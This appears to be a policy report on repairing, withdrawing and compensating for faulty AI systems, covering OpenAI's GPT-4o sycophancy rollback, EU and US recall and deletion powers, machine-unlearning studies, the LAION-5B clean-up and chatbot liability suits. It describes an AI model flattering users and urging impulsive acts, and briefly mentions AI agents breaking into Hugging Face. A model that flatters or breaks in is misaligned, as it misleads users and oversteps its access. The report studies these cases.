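The last step is to confirm that the repair worked. Suppose an AI assistant missed 12 percent of heart attacks in women and the new version misses 5 percent. A single hospital sees too few heart attacks in women to notice the difference, but across 50 similar hospitals the number missed in six months would fall from about 72 to 30. The developer should also rerun its older tests, in case the repair broke something that used to work.

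### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI went through most of these steps in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, far too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Such a model could easily reassure a patient who hopes her chest pain isn't serious.

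| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving; changed its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full return to the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished the rollback for free users, then for paying users |
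| Friday 2 May | Published a detailed explanation |

The Decoder (2025) reports the order on the Tuesday. The rollback took about 24 hours for a service that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, has 500 million weekly users.

The flattery came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like agreement. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update.

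OpenAI promised to add such a test, to let behavioural problems block a release, and to announce even subtle updates. These changes are sensible, but the only evidence for them is the company's own account. No regulator ordered the rollback or checked the repair. For B, the most useful lesson is probably that the testers vaguely sensed a real problem that the measurements missed.

### Who can order a correction, withdrawal or recall

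The AI Act divides the power to force a company to correct or withdraw a faulty system or model. National market surveillance authorities, which also police the safety of ordinary products, will handle high-risk systems. Orrick (2024) notes that the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

A national authority that finds a high-risk system in breach must give the company a deadline of at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does nothing, the authority can itself restrict or withdraw the system. It can also demand action over a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people. This matters for the triage assistant because no rule sets a maximum error rate for women. These powers depend on the high-risk rules, which have been postponed. Until those rules start, authorities can use medical-device law if the assistant counts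 as a medical device.

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models extend to recall. Oddly, the text on its *Article 93* page requires a prior evaluation for measures to reduce a risk but not for restriction, withdrawal or recall. Every measure must still be "necessary and appropriate". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats restriction, withdrawal and recall as steps for the most extreme case. The Commission would probably have to show a court that no milder measure would be enough.

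No US agency has a general power to recall an AI model. The Food and Drug Administration can order the recall of a medical device that is likely to cause serious harm or death. That power might cover the assistant but not A's model. H.R. 8094 is a disclosure bill and would not create a general recall power.

| Law or proposal | Who acts | Strongest measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
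| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | Recall | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission | Recall | Since August 2026; no public use yet |
| US medical-device law | Food and Drug Administration | Recall | In force |
| US consumer-protection law | FTC | Order to delete data and models | In force, but the FTC has become reluctant |
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | Fine | In force |
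| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Government, through a court | Block on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Draft |

Governments can also force a change to an AI system without the power to recall it. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. The social network X, which offers Grok to its users, restricted the feature within days. Other governments were threatening action at the same time, so the change can't be attributed to the two blocks alone. The EU has since banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. According to Latham & Watkins, the ban took effect on 2 December.

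### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

X could restrict Grok quickly, and OpenAI could replace GPT-4o in a day, because each company controlled the servers its model ran on. When a developer hosts its own model, other companies' products send each question to the developer's servers, so the developer has to change only one copy.

If A has published the model's parameters, anyone may have a copy. At two bytes per parameter, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A can withdraw the file and publish a corrected one, but a complete recall is impossible because A can't delete other people's copies, which will work indefinitely without contacting A.

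A regulator could still order B and C to stop using their copies, since both are known companies with something to lose. That would deal with most of the danger from a bad triage assistant, but it would do very little about a model that strangers use to make illegal images, because those users are hard to find and won't obey a notice.

### Orders to delete a model

The strongest remedy US regulators have used against a model is a deletion order, which requires a company to destroy a model built on unlawfully obtained data. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces this remedy to the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which had deceptively harvested Facebook users' data and trained algorithms on it to target advertisements.

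The next case was Everalbum, a photo-storage app company that trained face-recognition models on its users' photos and misled them about their control over this. It also kept photos after users deactivated their accounts, despite having led them to believe it would delete the photos. The FTC's 2021 order gave the company 90 days to destroy the models. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had done so, according to Mintz (2024).

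JOLT Digest reports that FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra contrasted Everalbum's treatment with that of Google and Facebook, which had paid $170 million and $5 billion in earlier cases but kept their algorithms.

In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled an FTC case over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children, which had collected their data without proper parental consent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) reports a $1.5 million penalty and an order to delete the data and any models built on them. The FTC had not accused Kurbo of training any models, so there may have been none to delete.

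The Rite Aid case, announced in December 2023, extended the remedy from unlawful collection to harmful use. The pharmacy chain's face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The FTC required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. Similar orders followed against several data companies, the last in January 2025. But a 2023 order let Ring, which makes home cameras, keep a model if deleting it was technically infeasible.

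The FTC has since become much less willing to use the remedy. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) connects the agency's approach to President Trump's January 2025 order to remove barriers to American AI. In December 2025, the agency cancelled a settlement over AI-written product reviews, partly because the settlement burdened innovation (Alston & Bird, *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*). The FTC still orders companies to delete data, as it did with an education company in June 2026, according to Mealey's.

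On 30 March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to the face-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement required no deletion. Commissioner Mark Meador said the same day that people view deletion as among "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained open (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

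Clarifai deleted the photos anyway, along with the models it had trained on them, and certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* points out that nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai didn't say how long it had used the models, and it isn't known whether other models derived from them survive. Clarifai can't have lost much by deleting the photos and models twelve years after the transfer.

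### Whether deletion is a fair remedy

The best argument for ordering a company to delete a model trained on data it had no right to use is that the company shouldn't profit from that data. If it deletes only the data, it keeps the product it took the data to build, and the model may still reveal private facts or make inferences from them. A large enough fine could also deter companies, but regulators find it hard to determine the amount, and a company that has paid can keep using the model.

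Wilf-Townsend accepts these arguments but objects to the way the FTC words its orders. The orders cover any model built "in whole or in part" on unlawful data, which he calls a "no bad bytes" rule. The rule applies regardless of how much the data contributed, whether the company knew about the problem, or what the model is worth to everyone else.

Applying the rule to company A would be absurd. The author's novel is such a small part of the corpus that its share of the $11 million training cost is about ten cents. Destroying the model would also shut down company B's assistant, which hospital C uses.

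In a lawsuit, the threat of having to destroy a model could be enough to extract a large settlement. The New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of every OpenAI model that incorporates its articles, under a section of the Copyright Act on equipment for making unlawful copies. No court had ruled on this remedy when Wilf-Townsend wrote. European regulators may have a similar power under data-protection law. The NALSAR Tech Law Forum quotes guidance that they could order the erasure of a dataset or of "the AI model itself", and notes the same problem with proportionality.

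Wilf-Townsend wants courts to weigh the company's culpability, the hardship to everyone affected, and whether a narrower remedy would work. That seems right. Deletion suited Everalbum, which built its product from its users' photos. It would also suit a developer that had knowingly built much of its model on stolen medical records. If the problem is one book among billions of documents, a payment and removal of the book from the next training run make more sense. Any order should also give hospitals and other customers time to switch, as Everalbum's 90 days would have done.

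### Machine unlearning

A narrower remedy would be to remove only the unlawful data's effect on the model. The surest way is to retrain without the data, which Stanford HAI calls "exact deletion". *AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) considers this impractical for large models. A developer can reduce the amount of retraining by dividing the data into, say, ten parts and training a separate model on each. Deleting data from one part then requires retraining only that part's model. But ten small models together are usually less capable than one large one.

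Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result by adjusting the finished model. One common method reverses ordinary training, which changes the model's parameters to make passages in the training data more probable. The developer changes the parameters to make a given passage less probable, while also training on other text so that the model doesn't forget everything else. These methods take little computing power, but IAPP warns that they often leave traces of the data.

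Tests suggest that unlearning can leave large traces of what a model learned. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, retaught them some of those facts, and tested them on the rest. The models regained 88 percent of their original accuracy on these remaining facts, so the unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than erased it.

The same year, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that unlearned knowledge could return without any retraining. They rounded the parameters of unlearned models to save memory, as people routinely do before running a model on a small computer. Models unlearned with methods designed to keep them useful retained 21 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average before rounding, and 83 percent after heavy rounding. This was probably because unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding erased the change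 in many of them.

Leaving material out of the training data works better than making a trained model unlearn it. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The effect of the filtering withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than the unlearning methods could resist.

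Unlearning may still be good enough for a hosted model, because A can stop users from retraining it and block some answers with a filter. It's a poor way to repair a model that people can download and alter. It also can't help with the chest-pain fault if missing data caused it, because A would need to add knowledge to the model rather than remove it.

### The LAION-5B dataset

LAION-5B, released in 2022 by the German non-profit LAION, is the best-documented case of a large dataset that its makers had to withdraw. It had more than 5.8 billion entries, each pairing a link to an online image with text. The image generator Stable Diffusion was among the models trained on it. LAION had filtered the links for illegal material before releasing them.

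In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset included links to images of child sexual abuse that the filters had missed. Viewing such images is harmful and generally illegal, so Thiel used software to find them. He concentrated on images that LAION's classifier had rated as very likely to be unsafe, and compared their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. He then searched for similar images and used other classifiers to find new candidates. The researchers viewed no abuse images, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

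Thiel found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. The validated images make up about one in 5.8 million entries in the dataset. Even so, Thiel told the site that anyone who had downloaded the full set of images certainly held illegal material, unless they had taken extraordinary precautions.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and urged users to delete or clean their copies. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, since earlier notice would have let LAION remove the links before the press reported them.

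The clean-up took eight months. LAION obtained 16.2 million fingerprints of known abuse images and links from British and Canadian child-protection groups, and more from Thiel. It could compare them with its dataset without opening any links because it had already calculated fingerprints of the dataset's images. It had done so in early 2023 to guard against the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues described.

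LAION found and removed 2,236 matching links, including Stanford's 1,008. It calls this an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But the bound applies only to images that the child-protection groups already knew about, and nobody knows how many others the dataset contained.

On 30 August 2024 LAION released two cleaned versions. For the main one it also removed about 65 million entries (1.1 percent of the original) that had high risk scores and suspicious text. For the stricter version it removed 176 million, including most pornography. People with old copies can compare them with a new version and delete the entries that the new version no longer contains. The comparison reveals millions of harmless links along with the illegal ones, so nobody can use it as a directory of abuse images.

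LAION couldn't make anyone do this. It had distributed only links, and each user had downloaded the images separately, so there was no central collection to destroy. LAION had even less control over the models. Cleaning the dataset didn't change Stable Diffusion, whose parameters anyone could download.

Stanford recommended that people stop distributing models trained on the dataset "where feasible". In Fortune (2023), Thiel suggested that legitimate websites stop offering the older versions. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed the model from Hugging Face around the time of the dataset's re-release. By then the model had been public for almost two years, and other people's copies remained online.

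### Destroying the data but keeping the model

In its book settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy the books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, along with copies made from those files, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. Unlike the FTC's deletion orders, the settlement did not require it to destroy any model. This fits the ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic, in which the court faulted Anthropic for the pirated copies but not for the training.

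| Case | Data | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Order to delete photos | Order to delete |
| WW, 2022 | Order to delete children's data | Order to delete, if any existed |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Order to delete images, including those held by others | Order to delete |
| OkCupid and Clarifai, 2026 | No order; Clarifai deleted the photos | No order; Clarifai deleted them |
| LAION-5B, 2023–2024 | LAION withdrew and cleaned it; old copies remained | No order; copies remained online |
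| Anthropic books | Agreement to destroy pirated files | Anthropic keeps them |

Destroying the files helps the author somewhat because Anthropic can't train its next model on the same pirated copy. Anthropic could still buy a printed copy and scan it, which the judge also held to be fair use.

Outsiders can't easily check these deletions. Everalbum and Clarifai reported their own compliance, and even an honest company can overlook a backup or a copy on an engineer's computer. An independent auditor could use hashes to search a company's storage for the forbidden files, but would also need the company's records to find any text the company had extracted from the books and saved in another format.

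## Compensating people harmed by a faulty system

Repairing the triage assistant protects future patients, but a woman whose heart attack it missed may need money for treatment and lost earnings. If nobody offers her that money, she has to sue company A, company B or hospital C.

### Negligence and strict liability

The traditional claim is negligence, which requires an injured person to prove that a company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. Under strict liability, the person has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

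The difference matters if B took reasonable care. Suppose B tested the assistant on as many real cases as a careful company of its size would, and the problem with women's chest pain didn't show up. A negligence claim would probably fail, but a strict-liability claim could still succeed because the product was unsafe. The usual justification for strict liability is that B can spread the cost of injuries over all its customers, while the patient would otherwise bear hers alone.

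Either claim is hard to prove. The patient has, at best, a copy of her conversation, and one bad answer doesn't prove a defect, since good triage nurses also miss some heart attacks. To show that the assistant is worse than it should be, she needs the results for thousands of other patients. If a bottle had exploded, she could have an expert examine the glass, but the model runs on A's servers, and A may have replaced the version she used.

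### What the EU directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. Lawmakers corrected that date from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product. A substantially modified product counts as new, so a big enough update could bring an older AI assistant under the new rules.

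The directive covers software however customers get it, so B can't avoid it by calling the assistant an online service. But information is not a product, and B might argue that "see a doctor in the morning" is only information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not liable under the 1985 rules for a health tip that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The patient could answer that the newspaper printed a fixed text, whereas B's software generated the advice. The patient should probably win on this point, because otherwise the directive would cover very few chatbot injuries. No court has yet decided it under the new directive.

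A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's foreseeable use, its users' needs and any ability to keep learning after its release. If the product is meant to prevent harm, like a smoke alarm, they also consider whether it failed to do so. Warnings can't make an unsafe product safe, so a line reading "this is not medical advice" wouldn't protect B.

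The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of private data. Compensation covers lost income, medical bills and, where national law allows, pain and suffering. Contracts and national laws may not cap what a company owes.

### Which countries have adopted it

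The directive works through national laws, which are due by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia the furthest along. Seven, including France, had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Some of the countries with drafts have probably finished since, but many are likely to be late. Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

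If a country has missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a patient there can't normally rely on the directive itself to sue a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the patient might be able to sue the state for the delay.

National laws will also differ slightly. Finland doesn't let companies argue in their defense that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany generally does. Finland's and Sweden's drafts may make it easier for a claimant to show that proof is too difficult. Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this, because it generally bars countries from setting stricter or more lenient rules.

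### The patient's claim

Suppose B puts the assistant on the EU market in March 2027. In June a woman tells it about chest tightness and nausea, and it advises her to see a doctor in the morning. She has a heart attack overnight and can no longer work full time. She sues B and A in a country that has adopted the directive.

Medical records and payslips prove her losses. To get evidence from the companies, she needs enough facts to make her claim plausible. Her saved conversation and the hospital's record of the heart attack would probably be enough to get evidence from B. To get it from A, she would also need some sign that the model itself was at fault, such as the same bad advice from A's own chatbot.

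The court can then order B to hand over its instructions to the model, its test results by sex, complaints from other hospitals and the log of her conversation. It can order A to hand over its medical test results and its records of the filter that removed patient forums. These could include the reasons for A's training choices, which regulators can see under EU documentation rules but B can't. The court can protect trade secrets by limiting who reads the documents. It can also make a company compile scattered data into a clear new document, so B can't just deliver millions of lines of logs.

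The directive requires disclosure only from the company she sues. If she sued B alone, she would have to rely on national procedure to get records from A, as she would to get them from hospital C, so she has a good reason to sue A too.

Suppose the documents show that the assistant missed 12 percent of heart attacks in women and 5 percent in men. The gap is good evidence of a defect, even if B argues that nurses on the telephone do no better, because it suggests that B could have made the assistant safer for women. If B later cut the rate for women to 5 percent, that alone wouldn't prove the old version defective, since under the directive a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

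She must then connect the defect to her injury. If a sound version would have missed 5 percent of heart attacks in women, it would have caught at least 7 of every 12 that the faulty one missed:

chance that the defect caused the bad advice ≥ (12 − 5) / 12 ≈ 58 percent

Suppose doctors also put the chance that prompt treatment would have prevented her injury at 80 percent. The chance that the defect caused the injury could then be as low as 47 percent (0.58 × 0.8). She might lose even where courts require only that something is more likely than not, and many European courts require much more. The directive's presumptions therefore matter a great deal:

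| What she shows | What the court must presume | In her case |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not disclose evidence as required | Defect | Only if A or B holds something back |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Possible under medical-device law; the AI Act's high-risk rules come later |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm | Defect | Unlikely, because the advice looked normal |
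| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Cause | Likely, once she has proved the defect |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, cause or both | Her best route if the evidence is incomplete |

The claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the model works. The companies can rebut every presumption, for example by proving that an ambulance would have come too late.

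### How missing records affect the claim

If company A kept a log of its filter settings and won't hand it over, the court must presume a defect. But a company only has to disclose evidence it has. If A never kept a log, this presumption may not apply, which seems to reward bad record-keeping.

Other parts of the directive reduce that reward. If safety law required the record, its absence can lead to a presumption that the product was defective. The directive gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. Gaps in the records also make her case harder to prove. That difficulty supports the last presumption in the table, and the gaps leave A with less evidence to rebut it.

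Because the AI Act's high-risk rules have been delayed, their logging requirements won't yet apply in June 2027. Unless medical-device law required the same logs, she can't make what might have been her easiest argument.

### Who pays, and which defences work

B is liable for the whole assistant, including A's model. A is also liable if its model was defective and made the assistant defective, but not if it proves that the fault lay in B's design. If both are liable, the injured person can collect the full amount from either, and A and B must then divide the cost between themselves.

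Hospital C isn't liable under the directive just for using the assistant, though the patient could sue the hospital for negligence if it cancelled the nurse checks. C's mistake wouldn't reduce what B owes her, but her own carelessness could. C would count as a manufacturer if it had put its name on the assistant. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warns that firms selling AI agents under their own brand also count as manufacturers.

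B can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. B's own ignorance is no excuse. This defence would be hard to prove because doctors have long known that heart attacks in women are easier to miss. B also can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if software under its control, such as an update, caused it.

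An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. Their right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a university gave away a model on those terms and B built the assistant on it, B alone would be liable. The exclusion ends if the supplier charges for the software or takes personal data for most purposes other than improving it. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a company gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services, or publishes a model's parameters without the training code.

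### Harms the directive leaves out

The directive doesn't compensate people for discrimination alone, so the nurse whom C's hiring software rejected couldn't use it, even if she proved that the software favoured men and cost her a year's wages. She would have to use equality law, which eases her burden of proof once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, but she may have no way to get those facts.

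If the assistant needlessly sends a woman to hospital, she might lose a day's pay of €150. She can't claim that either, because it is a purely financial loss. In a larger example from ActuIA, JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The directive doesn't make companies repay such losses.

This may make B too cautious. A missed heart attack could cost it hundreds of thousands of euros, while an unnecessary hospital visit costs it nothing in court, so it may keep its legal costs lowest by sending nearly everyone with chest pain to hospital.

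### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people making negligence claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a company's breach of duty caused what the AI did. The rejected nurse might have benefited, because the proposal wasn't limited to physical injury and property damage.

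In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the national governments. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the withdrawal was also part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law.

The agent break-ins of 2026 revived the argument. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October, Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a new liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that parts of it haven't started to apply. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute describes the gap that supporters of liability rules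 see: neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when a developer's experiments cause harm.

The Product Liability Directive and the AI Act do leave a gap. Hugging Face couldn't have claimed compensation under the Product Liability Directive after OpenAI's models broke in, because the directive compensates only individuals and doesn't cover a model that a developer has neither sold nor put into service. Fines under the AI Act don't go to victims. The 2022 proposal would have filled only part of the gap, since victims would still have had to show that the developer was at fault. Treating AI like a phone charger that explodes, as in Van Sparrentak's comparison, would require strict liability, and so a different law from the 2022 proposal.

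### What American courts have decided

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Lawyers can usually demand more documents than in Europe, so obtaining evidence is less of an obstacle. The bigger uncertainty is whether a chatbot legally counts as a product.

The main ruling so far came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. A mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app with chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that software can't be a product because it isn't a tangible good. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected that argument and let the claim continue, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that the judge followed the reasoning of earlier social media cases, which looked at how the platforms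 were designed.

The judge ruled at a stage when she had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. Her ruling is also narrow, because she treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned its design, such as missing age checks, and not the ideas expressed in it. That distinction could weaken the triage patient's claim, which is about the advice itself. The company settled in January 2026, so no jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

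Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the next big case, Raine v. OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, allege that OpenAI could have cut off conversations about self-harm, as it does with requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to. In February 2026 a California court grouped 12 cases, including this one, to manage them together, without ruling on their merits (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced about two dozen such suits by July and that lawyers expected at least 50.

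Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a case closer to the triage patient's. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice made him put off treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has added a claim about the testing of autonomous agents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages under consumer-protection law. OpenAI points to its parental controls and other protections for young users.

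The states can win their deception claims without proving that ChatGPT is a defective product. But civil penalties normally go to the state, so an injured user might still need her own lawsuit.

| Case | What a court has decided | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | One trial judge let the product claim continue | Everything else, because the company settled |
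| Raine and the grouped cases | A court will manage them together | Whether ChatGPT is a product, whether it was defective, and whether it caused the deaths |
| Lyons v. OpenAI, over a man's suicide | A federal judge let the case continue alongside related state cases | The same questions |
| Florida State University shooting | No ruling on OpenAI's request to dismiss at last report | OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product |
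| Eight state attorneys general | No ruling on the allegations at last report | Whether OpenAI misled consumers |

Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) covers the Lyons ruling. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* covers OpenAI's argument in the shooting cases. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described the families as finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

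### The AI LEAD Act and safe harbours

Congress could settle whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define them as products and create a federal right to sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a newer bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability, which would cover companies that use advanced models as well as those that make them.

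Other proposals would create safe harbours, which protect companies that meet a set standard. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would shield a developer from many lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors use its AI. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and the model's main instructions, and keep its documentation current. The shield wouldn't cover the triage assistant when patients use it at home, but if a nurse used it, an injured patient might be able to sue only the nurse or the hospital.

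This safe harbour would give developers a strong reason to publish, which most disclosure laws fail to do. But it could also protect a developer that documented a dangerous fault and left it in place. California's SB 813, as proposed in 2025, would have given a legal defence to developers certified by approved private bodies, so the quality of the protection would depend on the certifier. A better version would have courts presume that certified companies took reasonable care, but let patients rebut that presumption. The EU directive has no such safe harbour. A company that followed every rule is still liable for a defective product, unless the rules themselves caused the defect.

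### Liability compared with rules set in advance

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works best when companies know more than regulators about their risks, can pay for the harm they cause, and expect their victims to sue. B easily meets the first condition because it can find the problem with chest pain in women by testing, while no legislator has written a rule about it.

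The last condition is much weaker. If B cut the miss rate for women from 12 to 5 percent in 50 hospitals, it would prevent about 84 missed heart attacks a year. Suppose one in ten of these misses causes a lasting injury with damages of €200,000, for a total of €1.68 million a year. If every injured patient sued and won, B would have a strong financial reason to spend €100,000 on better tests. But Russell Localio and colleagues found in 1991 that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals had filed a claim. If only 2 percent of B's injured patients sued and won, B would expect to pay about €34,000 a year and might skip the tests.

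Disclosure can raise that share, because patients are more likely to claim if C tells them that the assistant was faulty. A rule that made B test the assistant separately on men and women before selling it wouldn't depend on anyone suing. B would also know in advance what it had to do, whereas a court might not decide until 2030 whether a 12 percent miss rate was a defect. But detailed rules can miss new dangers, and liability still applies to those.

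Liability can also drive suppliers away from useful products. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply after American suppliers of plastics for implants faced a surge in lawsuits. The lawsuits had no significant effect on patents for the plastics themselves. A is in a similar position, since medical customers may bring it little revenue and a lot of legal risk. It could ban medical use, which would leave B without a supplier. In 1998, Congress responded to the implant problem by protecting most suppliers of materials and parts from liability. The same protection would be harder to justify for A, because its choice of data may be what makes the assistant dangerous.

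Liability threatens small firms most, since one judgment could bankrupt a company like B. The EU directive lets a small software supplier and its customer agree that the customer won't recover compensation from the supplier, but this doesn't help B, which built the final product. Fully exempting small firms would leave patients without compensation, so insurance is the better answer if B can get it at a reasonable price. An insurer might require separate test results for men and women before covering the assistant.

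Insurers, however, are wary of covering AI. They have little data on AI losses so far, and one faulty model can cause claims at 50 hospitals at once. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. That July, a headline in Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) pointed to growing interest in such exclusions. Reed Smith advises companies to check their policies for exclusions before the EU rules start.

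The open-source exclusion protects volunteers and universities that couldn't afford to insure strangers' products. It leaves the risk with companies such as B, which choose the model and earn money from it. This division is reasonable if B can find out what it is using, so B should ask for good documentation even when the model is free.

Liability works worst for the disasters that the frontier laws address. Suppose A is worth $5 billion and its model helps cause a disaster that costs $100 billion. A court can't collect more than A has, so A has no financial reason to care about the other $95 billion. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed compulsory insurance, along with extra damages in smaller cases where a much bigger disaster was narrowly avoided. In the American nuclear industry, each reactor's owner buys about $500 million of insurance, and all the owners share further costs,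 up to roughly $16 billion in total. A similar fund could compensate more victims of an AI disaster, but it would pay only after the harm was done. For risks this large, legislators should rely mainly on tests and safeguards before release, and use liability for injuries like the triage patient's, which a company can afford to compensate.
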